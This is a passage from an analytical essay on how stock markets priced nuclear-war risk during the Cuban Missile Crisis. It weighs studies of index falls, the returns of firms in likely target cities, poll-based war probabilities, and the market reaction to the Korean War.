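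### Canada, Mexico and the worst 1 per cent of days

Burdekin and Siklos examined whether the crisis also affected stocks in Canada and Mexico, which were within range of the same missiles. They collected daily stock indices for both countries from the Toronto *Globe and Mail* and the Mexico City newspaper *Excelsior*, and compared them with the S&P index for 1960 to 1965. Canadian stocks fell 1.78 per cent on 23 October. Mexican stocks rose, and none of the thirteen days of the crisis was among Mexico's twenty worst days.

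The hand-collected Canadian series has a suspicious entry, a fall of 3.53 per cent on 25 July 1962. The *Globe and Mail* of 24 October described the previous day's losses in Toronto as the sharpest in four months, a period that includes 25 July. Either the series or the newspaper is wrong, or the newspaper was referring to a different index.

They also followed 38 American stocks, chosen partly because the press had singled out many of them after the speech, so the group does not represent the whole market. On 23 October, 31 of them fell or held steady, while a few oil and steel companies gained. They then tested each stock and the three national indices for structural breaks, which are dates when the relationship between returns and the variables used to predict them changes. Twenty-four of the stocks had no break from 1962 to 1965. Most of the rest had breaks in months other than October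 1962, chiefly in the late spring and summer of that year. Ford, NCR and Unisys had a break on 25 October, and North American Sugar had one on 29 October.

For the S&P index, they do find a break on 23 October, which they present as evidence that the speech mattered, but it appears only when they use data for 1962 alone. When they extend the data to the end of 1965, the October break disappears and the only American break falls on 14 June 1962. The 1962 data also contain a second break on 14 November, so the statistical regime that supposedly began with the crisis lasted about three weeks. That is very little data for estimating a new relationship, and the result is odd because greater uncertainty went with higher stock returns during those weeks.

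A more direct test is whether returns were lower than usual during the thirteen days. In a simple regression, they were not lower in any of the three countries. In a model that lets volatility vary over time, American returns were lower by 0.38 percentage points a day (standard error 0.18), or about 3.4 per cent over the nine trading days. This is the paper's best evidence for a significant but modest effect, but the choice of dates blurs it, because five of the nine trading days ended before Kennedy spoke, when the public knew nothing about the missiles. In the same model, volatility stood out on three occasions between 1962 and 1965: the spring slump, the missile crisis and Kennedy's assassination.

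Burdekin and Siklos rely most on a different method, quantile regression. An ordinary regression estimates how a variable changes the average return, while a quantile regression can estimate how it changes the return on a very bad day, here the level that returns fall below only 1 per cent of the time. This is sensible because fear of a catastrophe might make the worst days worse even if it leaves the average return unchanged.

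The variable they use is uncertainty, which they had to measure indirectly because no daily market in stock index futures existed in 1962. They chose kurtosis, a statistic that shows how far the variation in a series comes from a few extreme values:

kurtosis = average of (return − mean)⁴ ÷ [average of (return − mean)²]²

Kurtosis gives great weight to outliers because it raises deviations from the mean to the fourth power. It is high when most days are quiet and a few are wild, and investors in such a market might reasonably feel uncertain about what comes next.

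Kurtosis is a weak proxy for uncertainty even over long periods, because it describes the shape of a set of returns and stays the same if every return doubles. Burdekin and Siklos also calculate it over only three days, and by the formula above the kurtosis of any three returns is exactly 1.5 unless they are all equal. It is 1.5 for returns of −6, 0 and 1 per cent, and also for returns of −0.1, 0 and 0.2 per cent. A constant cannot explain anything, so they must have used a variant they do not describe, perhaps one that measures each return from a longer-run average. That measure would be high whenever one day stood out from its neighbours, so a fall of 0.3 per cent between two flat days would score about as high as a fall of 6 per cent.

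Burdekin and Siklos estimate that when American kurtosis rises by one unit, the threshold for the worst 1 per cent of days drops by 1.08 percentage points in the United States, 1.28 in Canada and 1.07 in Mexico. The drop is 0.28 to 0.40 points for the worst 10 per cent of days, and the effect on the average or median day is small or absent. They conclude that the crisis increased the effect of uncertainty on the largest falls.

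The regressions do not support that conclusion, because they run from 1962 to 1965 and the reported results for the three indices contain no separate term for the crisis. They show that high kurtosis went with larger losses on bad days over the four years. Part of the American result may also be automatic, because if the three days include the day whose return is being explained, a large fall in a calm week produces high kurtosis by itself. With fewer than 600 usable days, the worst 1 per cent amounts to five or six days. One of the six largest American falls in those four years occurred during the missile crisis, but none of the six largest in either Canada or Mexico did.

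The regressions for the 38 individual stocks do include a term for the thirteen days of the crisis, and replace kurtosis with a measure of how far each stock departed from the market. The crisis lowered returns on the worst 1 per cent of days for many companies, but raised returns on the worst 10 per cent of days for several. These results are at least about the crisis, but they rest on the same nine trading days, more than half of which came before the speech.

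### A market that had already fallen

According to City A.M., the S&P index had already lost 27 per cent by June 1962, months before Kennedy spoke, and investors had probably priced in a nuclear stand-off. Christensen also raises the possibility that the market "knew better" than the government and had fallen early. If they are right, the small drop in October was the last part of a much larger decline.

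The timing suggests that tension over Cuba did not cause the 1962 stock slump, which was worst in May and June. On 22 August, the CIA warned that the Soviet Union might try to send missiles to Cuba. The State Department briefed reporters on a military build-up there two days later, and the Soviet-Cuban arms agreement became public on 3 September. Before the slump, the main Cuban news of the year was Cuba's expulsion from the Organization of American States and an American trade embargo, both several months old by May. By the time investors could read about Soviet arms in Cuba, stocks had recovered part of their losses.

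Christensen ultimately blames the slump on tight money, which weakens his suggestion that investors had foreseen the crisis. He adds that the Federal Reserve stopped stocks from falling further by easing its policy when the crisis came. But according to Stone's report, the Federal Reserve made its decision on bank reserves before the speech, to supply the extra money that the economy needs every autumn. Its only later policy change that year, in December, was towards slightly tighter credit.

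Early news of the Cuban crisis more plausibly lowered stock prices in autumn than in the May slump. By 9 September the *New York Times* was writing of a "new Cuban crisis". On Friday 21 September the Soviet Union warned that war was possible, and on Monday 24 September the S&P index fell 1.84 per cent, one of its larger falls of the year. One coincidence of dates proves little, but it is better evidence of a Cuban effect than the May slump.

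News of the crisis leaked just before the speech. The *New York Times* reported on a possible blockade on Sunday 21 October, and rumours of a crisis spread on Monday. The paper's Tuesday headline, "Stocks Plunge Early on Crisis, but Rally", describes Monday's trading, before Kennedy spoke. Finer's figure of 2.63 per cent starts from Monday's close, so it excludes that day's loss. Starting from Friday's close would include the loss, but also any selling for other reasons on a day when investors knew something was wrong but not what it was.

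## Whether firms in likely target cities fell further

The fall of 2.63 per cent on 23 October is an average across companies with very different prospects in a nuclear war, and we can't tell from it what investors feared. Fear of higher taxes, rationing or a recession would also have lowered stocks. Comparing companies removes whatever affected them all equally. Suppose two firms make the same product, one in New York and one in a small town in Iowa. A tax rise should hurt both about as much, but a Soviet attack would probably hurt the New York firm more. If the New York firm's shares fell further on the news, investors may have feared an attack.

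The historian Niall Ferguson argued in 2008 that investors in 1962 either could not grasp how destructive a nuclear war would be or saw no point in acting on it. If he is right, shares in the New York and Iowa firms should fall by the same amount. The same should happen if investors expect a war to destroy everything, because neither firm would then be worth anything. The comparison can therefore only detect fear of a war that some companies would survive.

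### 601 companies and their headquarters

Finer compared 387 New York Stock Exchange companies headquartered in the ten most populous US urban areas with 214 headquartered elsewhere in the country, using the locations given in their annual reports. Population is a reasonable guide to where people thought the Soviet Union would attack. In secret war games run for the National Security Council, the bombs fell on the main centres of population, industry and government as well as on military bases. In a 1951 Gallup poll, the public expected the biggest and most important cities to be hit first, particularly New York.

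For each trading day, he split every company's return into four parts:

return = big-city effect + industry effect + effect of common factors + noise

The big-city effect, which applies only to companies in the ten areas, is the number of interest. The industry effect is the same for all companies within each of 49 industries. The common factors are three influences that Fama and his colleague Kenneth French identified: the movement of the whole market, the difference in returns between small and large companies, and the difference in returns between companies whose share prices are low and high relative to their accounting value. The third term adjusts for how strongly each company's shares usually respond to these influences.

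On 23 October, shares of big-city firms returned 0.73 percentage points less than those of other firms, after controls, with a t-statistic of 3.87. The t-statistic is the size of an estimate divided by its standard error, and researchers usually take values above about 2 seriously. The true gap could plausibly lie between about 0.4 and 1.1 points. Without controls the estimated gap is 0.78 points, so the controls did not create the result.

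Even the threat of New York's destruction could produce a gap this small, because the gap depends on both how much the chance of war rose and how much more big-city companies would lose than others. If a war would cost big-city companies 90 per cent of their value and other companies 70 per cent, a gap of 0.73 percentage points corresponds to a rise of about 3.7 points in the chance of war. If the other companies would lose only 50 per cent, the rise is about 1.8 points. These are risk-neutral probabilities, meaning those implied by prices. They overweight bad outcomes because money is worth more in them, so investors' actual estimates could be lower still.

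The next table shows the gap between companies in each urban area and companies outside the top ten. Finer left out Washington, which had only two companies.

| Headquarters | Companies in sample | Gap on 23 October (percentage points) | t-statistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | 207 | −0.78 | 3.52 |
| Chicago | 56 | −0.69 | 2.00 |
| Philadelphia | 33 | −0.24 | 0.58 |
| Detroit | 26 | −1.01 | 3.05 |
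| Pittsburgh | 19 | +0.05 | 0.09 |
| Los Angeles | 16 | −0.94 | 1.47 |
| St. Louis | 14 | −0.05 | 0.05 |
| Boston | 7 | −2.09 | 2.05 |
| San Francisco | 7 | −3.15 | 2.60 |

The most extreme figures, for San Francisco and Boston, deserve little weight because each is based on only seven companies. The figures for New York, Chicago and Detroit matter more. Pittsburgh fits the theory poorly. As the centre of the American steel industry, it was an obvious target, but its companies did no worse than those in smaller places.

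### Fear of bombs or a war economy

Investors had another reason to treat companies differently, because Kennedy had told Americans to expect a long period of sacrifice and newspapers wrote about a return to a war economy. Industries' abnormal returns on 23 October, after allowing for the three common factors, closely fit these expectations.

| Strongest industries | Abnormal return (%) | Weakest industries | Abnormal return (%) |
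|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | +4.45 | Toys and recreation | −3.96 |
| Steel | +3.81 | Personal services | −2.81 |
| Ships and railway equipment | +2.19 | Construction | −2.74 |
| Coal | +2.16 | Real estate | −2.40 |
| Electrical equipment | +1.88 | Tobacco | −2.13 |

Steel shares rose 1.41 per cent and aircraft shares 0.60 per cent, while toy and recreation shares fell 8.84 per cent. Burdekin and Siklos quote a report in the Toronto *Globe and Mail* that buyers of defence shares were hoping for new government contracts. They point out that defence companies mostly made conventional arms, which would be of little use in a nuclear strike.

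The simple average of the five strongest industries is 5.7 points above that of the five weakest. Choosing the strongest and weakest industries after the fact guarantees a large gap on that day, but the later changes in the gap are informative. It shrank sharply on 24 October, when news came that Khrushchev had promised not to act rashly, and was almost gone on 29 October, the first trading day after he agreed to withdraw the missiles.

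The war-economy explanation could account for the city result if big cities had more toy makers and fewer steel mills. The industry controls address most of this concern. Pittsburgh's companies, for instance, outperformed those in smaller places by 1.14 points without the controls and by almost nothing with them. But two companies in the same industry, such as makers of military radios and television sets, can have very different prospects in a rearmament. When Finer used a different industry classification, the big-city effect shrank to −0.58 points (t = 2.47). He traces the loss of significance to a single category, electronic and electrical equipment, where one would expect military and household suppliers to be grouped together. Under his main classification, dropping any one industry had little effect on the result.

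### The gap over the following weeks

If fear of bombs caused the gap, the gap should have closed as the danger passed. It eventually did, but the timing was odd. Without controls, the gap narrowed on 24 October along with the industry gap, then widened until 8 November. It narrowed sharply on 9 November, the first trading day after the Pentagon published photographs of the missiles' removal. It had mostly disappeared by the time Kennedy lifted the quarantine. With controls, the pattern is similar, except that a gap reappeared after the crisis.

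The gap on the first day is better evidence of a link with Cuba than its later course. Finer takes the narrowing on 9 November as support for the link, and the timing is suggestive. But Khrushchev's announcement on 28 October was much bigger news than the photographs, so the gap should have shrunk the next day. Perhaps investors wanted proof. Secretary of State Dean Rusk warned on 28 October that it was too early to call the crisis over, and Kennedy complained on 2 November that the removal of weapons was going slowly. But the industry gap closed at once, and it is hard to see why investors would stop expecting a war economy on 29 October yet keep marking down companies in target cities for another week and a half.

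The results also differ by company size. Among the larger half of the companies, the big-city effect on 23 October was −0.99 points (t = 4.49), and the later reversal was clearer than in the full sample. Among the smaller half, the effect was −0.30 points and not statistically significant. The gap between small companies in big cities and those elsewhere then grew to more than one point by early November and had not closed by the end of the crisis.

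Finer suggests that investors already knew where large companies were but learned where small ones were only during the crisis. Every annual report gave the company's headquarters address, so this would mean that investors had not bothered to look. That is possible, but the evidence is thin. The difference between the two first-day estimates is only about 1.4 times its standard error, if the estimates are independent. Small companies in big cities also seem to have been lagging before Kennedy spoke, which would explain why they did not recover when the missiles left.

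### Chance and ordinary market swings

A gap of 0.73 points might also have arisen by luck. To check, Finer randomly shuffled the "big city" labels among the companies 1,000 times and repeated the calculation. None produced a gap as large as the real one; the largest was 0.70 points. Among larger companies, where the real gap was 0.99 points, about seven shuffles in 1,000 produced a gap as large as the real one.

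Shuffling the labels shows that a random group of companies would rarely do so badly. It can't rule out that New York companies did badly together that day for some unrelated reason, because it scatters them across both groups. A second test, which handles this problem better, kept the real labels and measured the gap on each of 1,000 trading days between October 1960 and October 1964. With all controls, the gap on 23 October 1962 was the largest of the thousand, and the next largest was 0.63 points in favour of big-city companies. Without controls it was only the fourth largest, so gaps of that size did sometimes occur on days without a nuclear crisis.

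The second test also showed that companies in big cities tended to do worse than others on days when the whole market fell, and better when it rose. The market's overall fall could therefore explain some of the gap on 23 October, and the rally could explain some of the narrowing in November.

Goldsmith-Pinkham and Lyu (2025) show in *Causal Inference in Financial Event Studies* how badly a study of a single date can mislead. Any error in measuring how strongly a group of shares responds to the market is multiplied by the market's movement that day, and there are no other dates to average it out. After news broke in November 2008 that Timothy Geithner would become US Treasury Secretary, financial companies whose executives had met him seemed to gain about 2.6 per cent more than other financial companies over the following days. But the connected companies usually moved by 1.43 per cent for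 each 1 per cent move in the market, against 0.83 for the others, and the market had jumped by more than 6 per cent on two days running. When Goldsmith-Pinkham and Lyu instead compared the connected companies with a mixture of stocks from the whole market that had behaved the same way beforehand, the gain shrank to 0.4 per cent and was no longer statistically significant.

The same error is unlikely to explain the 1962 result. The market fell by 2.63 per cent that day, so it would take an error of 0.28 in the relative market sensitivity of the two groups to create a gap of 0.73 points. The measured sensitivities were 0.99 for big-city companies and 0.92 for the rest, and the controls already allow for that difference of 0.07. On 28 May 1962, the market fell by 6.95 per cent. If big-city companies simply did worse in proportion to the market's fall, the gap that day should have been about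 1.9 points. It must have been 0.63 points or less, because the day of the 0.73-point gap was the only one in the four years with a gap above 0.63.

Finer also ran a check that did not require choosing the common factors in advance. It used a method developed in *Matrix Completion Methods for Causal Panel Data Models* (Athey, Bayati and colleagues, 2017), which fills in missing entries in a table from the patterns in the rest. The table had a row for each company and a column for each trading day, and Finer blanked out the returns of big-city companies on 23 October. The method filled the blanks using how those companies had moved with others over the previous 18 months and how the others moved on 23 October. Many patterns could fit the visible entries, so the method penalises complicated ones and looks for a few shared movements that explain most of the table. The filled-in numbers estimate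 what big-city companies would have returned if location had made no difference. Their actual returns were lower by 0.68 points, or 0.98 among larger companies. Both gaps were again the largest in the 1,000-day window.

This is the closest equivalent to the test that the Geithner result failed. Athey and colleagues show that their method is closely related mathematically to the matched-mixture approach. The calculation was too slow to include separate industry effects here, so the method can pick up an industry pattern only if it had appeared in the previous 18 months. A sudden shift by investors from toy stocks to aircraft stocks may not have.

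### Florida, Texas and the missile fields

Finer also grouped companies by state. The six companies in Florida did 3.22 points worse on 23 October than companies in the less exposed states, and the fifteen in Texas did 1.88 points worse. He interprets this as concern about their closeness to Cuba. The economists Paul Raschky and Liang Choon Wang, whose work Burdekin and Siklos describe, found a similar pattern in births, with fertility rising nine months after the crisis in states nearer the island.

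Closeness to Cuba, however, is a poor measure of nuclear danger. The Soviet Union could also attack with bombers, submarines and missiles from its own territory, and American intelligence expected the longer-range missiles planned for Cuba to reach almost the whole country. An invasion of Cuba or fighting at sea would have disrupted business in Florida far more than in Ohio. The Florida result therefore fits fear of a conventional war in the Caribbean at least as well as fear of a nuclear attack, and six companies are too few to support a firm conclusion.

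A sharper test is to look at companies headquartered in eight states with major military sites, including Nebraska, Kansas and Arizona. In the 1962 war game, Soviet weapons struck the hardened missile sites there at ground level, which would have produced especially heavy fallout. Newspapers had reported on American missile bases, so investors could have known about the danger. Yet the average gap for these companies was −0.01 points. This seems to count against the idea that investors were working out who would be hit, but the group contains only ten companies, and their headquarters may be hundreds of miles from the nearest missile.

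That last difficulty applies to the whole study, since a company with its head office in Manhattan may have its factories in Ohio and its customers everywhere. Finer argues that this makes his result conservative, because scattered operations reduce the measured difference between the two groups. He is right if that is the only problem, but New York companies may also have differed in other ways that mattered that day, such as who owned their shares. People tend to invest in companies close to home, so if frightened New Yorkers sold more than other Americans, local shares would have fallen further even if nobody had thought about where the bombs would land. This explanation is hard to dismiss because more than half of the big-city companies were in New York. The best evidence against it is that shares in Chicago and Detroit companies fell by about as much.

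## Whether prices matched what people believed about nuclear war

The gap between companies in likely target cities and other companies suggests that some investors thought about nuclear attack, but they may still have marked the whole market down too little. To judge that, we need a separate measure of how likely people thought war was. Gallup polls provide one, because they asked Americans at least 21 times between 1950 and 1965 whether they expected another world war within five years.

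### The odds implied by a 2.63 per cent fall

Suppose that nuclear war was the only thing on investors' minds on 23 October 1962, and that interest rates stayed the same, as they very nearly did. Then

fall in stock prices = rise in the chance of war × share of stock value that war would destroy

A fall of 2.63 per cent means that the chance of war rose by 2.6 percentage points if war would make stocks worthless, or by 5.3 points if it would halve their value.

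These are risk-neutral probabilities. If a dollar after the war is worth four times as much to an investor as a dollar in peacetime, a risk-neutral rise of 5.3 points corresponds to a true rise of only about 1.4 points. The correction is smaller if the investor might die in the war. With even odds of survival, the post-war dollar is worth only twice as much on average, and the true rise is about 2.7 points. With a one-in-four chance of survival, it is worth the same as a peacetime dollar, and no correction is needed. Investors' actual estimates were therefore probably lower than the risk-neutral ones, but we can't say how much lower without knowing how many deaths they expected.

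The formula also leaves out any danger that prices already reflected on Monday evening. Burdekin and Siklos note that nuclear testing had peaked in 1961 and that doomsday scenarios were familiar by the time Kennedy spoke. Polls can help because they measure the level of fear as well as changes in it.

### What Americans told pollsters

Smith (2003) collected most of the relevant polls in *The Cuban Missile Crisis and U.S. Public Opinion*. The table shows some of them, along with surveys that Finer used.

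| Question | Date | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Is another world war likely within five years? | March 1951 | 76% yes |
| | August 1959 | 19% yes |
| | September 1961 | 53% yes |
| | April 1963 | 24% yes |
| Is there much danger of world war? | May–June 1962 | 37% much, 52% not much |
| Would sending American troops to Cuba be likely to bring all-out war with Russia? | September 1962 | 51% yes, 37% no |
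| Would a major war involve nuclear weapons? (college graduates) | Average of Cold War polls | 65% yes |
| What are your own chances of living through a nuclear war? | February 1963 | 5% very good, 37% even, 52% poor |
| Could the United States recover from a nuclear war? | December 1963 | Majority yes |

The last two rows matter for share prices. Gallup found that about nine in ten Americans thought they had no better than an even chance of surviving a nuclear war, yet most expected the country to rebuild. Finer reports that this held among the college graduates and richer people who were more likely to own shares. If they believed this, shares could still be worth something afterwards, at least to the owners' heirs.

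Fear of war also rose and fell quickly. The share of people who expected a world war within five years rose from 34 per cent in May 1960 to 47 per cent in July, after the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane.

No national poll measured expectations of war in the week after Kennedy's speech. The nearest substitute is a National Opinion Research Center (NORC) study, published as Caplovitz's *In the Shadows of the Bomb* (1963). Between 27 October and 4 November, interviewers returned to 547 people in two Illinois communities whom they had first questioned that spring. Smith reports that 45 per cent thought the Cuban situation had made war with Russia less likely, while 28 per cent thought it had made war more likely. He concludes that fear of war was "far from rampant" even at the peak of the crisis. But Khrushchev agreed to withdraw the missiles on 28 October, the second day of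 interviewing. Most of the answers therefore probably reflect relief, and they are weak evidence of what people thought on the morning of 23 October.

Burdekin and Siklos give a much lower figure. Citing Smith's article, they write that the public saw the danger of war as very low, "5% by February 1963". Smith's 5 per cent figure comes from April 1963, however, and is the share of people who expected a world war within the next year, not a probability of war. In the same poll, 24 per cent expected a world war within five years. The 5 per cent may also be slightly low compared with earlier years, because Gallup put the one-year question only to people who had said yes to the five-year one. The February date may come from a mix-up with Gallup's survival question that month, to which 5 per cent answered "very good".

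A poll taken five months after Kennedy lifted the quarantine cannot explain why stocks fell so little in October. It was among the most hopeful polls of the 1950s and 1960s, and Smith attributes that hope to how the crisis ended.

### From poll answers to probabilities

The share of people who call a war likely can differ from the probability they assign to it. If everyone put the chance of war at 40 per cent, it's possible that nobody would call it likely. If a quarter of people were certain of war and the rest dismissed it, 25 per cent would call it likely. To compare polls with prices, Finer had to convert this share into a probability and then work out how that probability would change when a crisis began.

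Finer's model has three states of relations between the superpowers: good, tense and crisis. Good relations can turn tense, and tense relations can either improve or become a crisis. A nuclear war can begin only during a crisis, which rules out surprise attacks and accidents in quiet times. Finer calls this an oversimplification but accepts it because war is much less likely outside a crisis.

He first estimated the five-year chance of nuclear war from polls of college graduates, his stand-in for investors. He multiplied the share who expected a world war by 0.65, the share who thought such a war would involve nuclear weapons. He then classed eight of the polls taken outside crises as good times and the other three as tense times. On average, 9 per cent of graduates expected a nuclear war within five years in good times, and 19 per cent did in tense times.

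To turn the shares into probabilities, he assumed that people who call a war likely put its chance at 50 per cent or more. He also assumed that a third of people put the chance at zero, because 33 per cent of graduates in a December 1963 survey chose 0 or 1 on a scale from 0 to 10. He spread everyone else along a hump-shaped curve and moved its peak until the share above 50 per cent matched the share who called war likely. On these assumptions, the median person put the chance of nuclear war within five years at 15 per cent in good times and 25 per cent in tense times.

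The next step was to work out how much of this danger belongs to each crisis. Between July 1953 and July 1965 the political scientist Richard Betts counted seven crises with at least a subtle nuclear threat, among them two over Taiwan, two over Berlin and the one over Cuba. They lasted 0.30 years on average. Finer looked for rates of moving between the states that would reproduce the 15 and 25 per cent figures as well as the frequency and spacing of the crises. The best fit has a hazard rate of 0.30 a year while a crisis lasts, so the chance that a typical crisis ends in nuclear war is about

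0.30 × 0.30 = 0.09, or 9 per cent

The absence of a nuclear war does not rule out a risk this high. If each of the seven crises had carried a 9 per cent risk, the chance of getting through all of them would have been about 52 per cent. In any case, Finer was testing whether prices were consistent with people's beliefs, which they could be even if those beliefs were wrong.

By a rough calculation, a crisis with a 9 per cent chance of ending in a war that halves the value of stocks should lower their price by about 4.5 per cent when it starts if investors care only about average returns, and perhaps by more if they dislike risk. Stocks fell by only 2.63 per cent.

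### The risk aversion needed to fit the prices

The rough calculation ignores that people want to save more in dangerous times, which supports prices. Finer therefore put his crisis odds into a version of Gabaix's rare-disaster model, with settings under which greater danger lowers stock prices. He assumed a 50 per cent chance of surviving a nuclear war, in line with the Gallup poll. He based the damage on a 1958 government war game, which predicted that output per worker might recover to half its pre-war level within a year. He used a 50 per cent loss of consumption as the best case and also tried losses of 75 and 90 per cent.

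That left four unknown numbers: relative risk aversion, impatience, the share of their value that Treasury bills would keep after a war, and the weight investors give to money that arrives after their death and goes to their heirs. He chose the values that brought the model closest to four facts. Two are the changes in stock prices and four-week bill yields on 23 October. The other two are the long-run averages of the stock price, about 30 times yearly dividends, and of the real bill yield, 1.95 per cent.

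| | Observed | 50% loss of consumption | 75% loss | 90% loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative risk aversion | | 2.00 | 1.62 | 1.41 |
| Share of value bills keep after a war | | 65% | 34% | 14% |
| Weight on money left to heirs (0 to 1) | | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.08 |
| Average real bill yield | 1.95% | 1.62% | 2.01% | 2.18% |
| Stocks when a crisis begins | −2.63% | −2.60% | −2.63% | −2.64% |
| Bill yield when a crisis begins (basis points) | −0.5 | +1.8 | −0.5 | −1.1 |
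| Stocks when good times turn tense | | −4.57% | −4.57% | −4.58% |
| Bill yield when good times turn tense (basis points) | | −13.3 | −10.4 | −8.7 |

A close fit is expected because the model has four unknowns and four targets, so it should be judged on whether the fitted values are believable. Estimated risk aversion is 2.00, 1.62 or 1.41, depending on how destructive the war is assumed to be. It is lowest for the most destructive war because the model has to match the same small fall in stocks in each case. The usual range is 2 to 5, and the best-known studies that explain stock returns by rare disasters use 3 or more.

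The case in which survivors lose half their consumption gives a risk aversion of 2.00, on the edge of the normal range. This is weak evidence that prices and polls agree for expected losses of up to half, because the case fits worst of the three. Bill yields rise when they should fall slightly, and their long-run average is too low. The case also requires investors to value money left to their heirs as highly as money they would live to spend. The 75 per cent case fits all four targets well, and its risk aversion is clearly below the usual range.

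Finer thinks even these values are too high. Newspapers reported that investors took the Cuban crisis more seriously than earlier ones, so they may have put the chance of it ending in war above 9 per cent. Investors also had other reasons to sell, such as the prospect of a war economy, but the model attributes the whole fall to nuclear war.

### Why tension costs more than a crisis

Surprisingly, the last two rows of the table show that in all three cases stocks lose about 4.6 per cent when relations turn from good to tense, over 70 per cent more than they lose when a crisis breaks out. Bill yields also fall by 9 to 13 basis points, whereas they hardly moved in October 1962.

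At Finer's estimated rates, the five-year chance of nuclear war rises from 15 to 25 per cent when relations become tense, but only to about 30 per cent when a crisis then begins. Tense relations turn into a crisis 1.45 times a year and return to good 0.40 times a year, so an investor who sees tension set in should expect three or four crises before it lifts. The chance rises less when a crisis begins because investors already expected crises and most of them end peacefully.

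If this is right, a study of 23 October misses most of the effect of nuclear danger on stocks. But the 4.6 per cent loss is the model's prediction, which Finer did not check against prices. That figure depends heavily on how he sorted the polls. For example, he counted May 1960 as good and July 1960 as tense, so stocks should have lost about 4.6 per cent at some point in between. He warns that such losses are hard to find because tension can build slowly, without a clear starting date.

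### Explaining the small fall

Some of the mismatch may come from counting losses only from Monday evening. The economist Barry Eichengreen, in a comment printed with Ferguson's *Earning from History?* (2008), notes that the Dow fell by 1.85 per cent on Monday, on rumours of American action over Cuba, and by another 2 per cent on Tuesday. The combined loss of about 3.8 per cent is much closer to the 4.5 per cent from the rough calculation. But it is unclear how much of Monday's fall to count. Companies in big cities did no worse than others that day, so investors may have been selling because they feared a clash over Cuba rather than an attack on the United States.

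The polls may also exaggerate what investors believed. Many people might call a war likely when they think its chance is 30 per cent. If so, Finer's probabilities and his odds for each crisis are too high. More importantly, prices depend on the people who trade, and Finer had no survey of them. He suggests that active investors may have resembled the third of graduates who thought nuclear war almost impossible. Pessimists could sell the shares they owned, but then had little reason to bet against the market, since they might not survive to collect their winnings. The optimists who bought from them would then have set the price. Odds of 5 per cent instead of 9 would be enough to close the gap, since the rough calculation then gives a fall of 2.5 per cent.

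Another possibility is that the people who traded were managing someone else's money. A fund manager who protected clients against nuclear war would gain little from it even if war came and she survived. If war didn't come, she would have to explain why her returns were lower than her competitors'. Finer notes that private investors had become much less active in 1962, so professionals may have mattered more than usual. These incentives are a good reason why funds might hold too little protection against nuclear war in normal times. They are a less convincing explanation for 23 October, when a manager who expected other people to panic could have helped her career by selling first.

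Investors may also have minded risk less than researchers assume. Researchers usually infer high risk aversion from the large gap between returns on stocks and bills, using a record of disasters that have already happened. If investors also feared a nuclear war worse than anything in that record, they would demand high returns on stocks even with modest risk aversion. In Finer's 75 per cent case, stocks return almost 4 percentage points a year more than bills in years without a disaster, with risk aversion of only 1.62. That is still less than the long-run gap of about 7 points, and one trading day in 1962 is weak evidence for revising estimates of risk aversion based on a century of returns.

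The remaining explanation in Finer's list is underreaction, meaning that investors' beliefs roughly matched the polls and they disliked risk as much as usual, but they still sold too little. Eichengreen describes a possible cause, which he calls disaster myopia. As time passes after a disaster, lenders and investors increasingly play down the chance of another, and those who stay cautious lose business to those who don't. By October 1962, investors had seen six nuclear crises in eight years end without a nuclear war. Researchers can normally detect underreaction because prices keep drifting in the same direction as people catch up with the news. That test doesn't work here because the news improved the next day and stocks rebounded.

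Investor optimism seems the most likely explanation because it requires the fewest assumptions. The odds of war that would make the rough calculation match the fall in prices are within the range ordinary Americans gave, and polls show that richer and better-educated people were less worried about war than others. But underreaction would have produced the same prices, and the two explanations can't be told apart without a record of what traders thought that Tuesday.

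### Ferguson's view that nuclear war was beyond pricing

Ferguson rejects any comparison of prices with probabilities. Investors in 1962 lacked some important facts, such as that American nuclear forces had gone to their highest alert short of war, but he doesn't think ignorance can explain their calm. He thinks they stayed calm because a war fought with many hydrogen bombs was "beyond the realm of probabilistic thinking". Investors could learn from 1914 how a conventional war might affect bonds and commodities, but they had no precedent for a nuclear one. He quotes the *Economist* of 27 October 1962, which described business reactions as bewildered because "no considered view is possible" and praised investors who had sat tight.

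The polls suggest that people could judge the danger. In September 1962 only 12 per cent of Americans had no opinion on whether an invasion of Cuba would lead to all-out war with Russia. Among those who thought such a war likely, 19 per cent wanted to invade, compared with 36 per cent of those who thought it unlikely. Some may have picked the forecast that suited their politics, but they still treated the question as meaningful. The lower returns of companies in target cities are further evidence that investors could imagine a nuclear war in some detail.

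Ferguson's argument that hedging was futile is more convincing. Burdekin and Siklos similarly conclude that pricing may break down as the worst case approaches total loss. This can't fully explain how markets behaved, since most Americans expected the country to recover and stocks did fall. But it could explain why stocks didn't fall further, as investors may have priced in only the wars they could imagine surviving.

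The economist Hélène Rey, who also commented on Ferguson's paper, objects that people who thought the world might end would run down their savings, even if no hedge could help them. In standard models they would, but a household gains very little by spending sooner when the chance of catastrophe is only a few per cent. Her objection is therefore much stronger for a war that people think probable than for the danger most investors seem to have seen in October 1962.

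## Korea, Berlin, Able Archer and other Cold War alarms

If Ferguson is right that nuclear war had become too destructive to price by 1962, investors should have responded more clearly to the outbreak of the Korean War, when the great powers would still have fought a world war mainly with conventional weapons. By Ferguson's figures, the Soviet Union had at most five usable atomic bombs and the United States had 369 when North Korea invaded the South on 25 June 1950. On the first day of trading after the invasion, American stocks fell about twice as far as they did after Kennedy's speech on Cuba. The larger fall fits his view, but investors had many reasons to sell that were unrelated to atomic bombs.

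### Stocks after the invasion of South Korea

The invasion of South Korea began on a Sunday. The *Economist*, which Ferguson quotes, reported a "violent overnight slump" that took the Dow from 224 to 214, a loss of 4.5 per cent. It also reported a "slight rally" after President Truman promised a strong response. The broader S&P index lost 5.38 per cent on the Monday.

The Dow kept falling until mid-July, when it was about 12 per cent below its level before the invasion of South Korea. It did not recover until late September, after the American landing at Inchon had turned the war. Ferguson calls the American reaction modest and short-lived by the standards of 1914 or 1939, though it looks less modest when measured over a few weeks.

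Ferguson dates China's entry into the war to 19 October and says it had a negligible effect on markets. But the first Chinese troops crossed the Yalu River in secret, so investors had no news to react to that day. They learned the scale of the intervention in late November, when a Chinese offensive drove the American army into retreat. On 30 November Truman told reporters that the use of the atomic bomb was under active consideration. A proper test would measure the market's reaction from those dates. Still, the Dow ended the year 5 per cent higher than before the North Korean invasion, at about 235, so the Chinese offensive did no lasting damage to share prices.

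Ferguson also finds little market reaction in April 1951, when Truman dismissed General Douglas MacArthur, who had pressed him to allow atomic attacks. The reaction to expect is unclear, because the dismissal removed an advocate of escalation but also revealed how seriously American leaders disagreed about the war.

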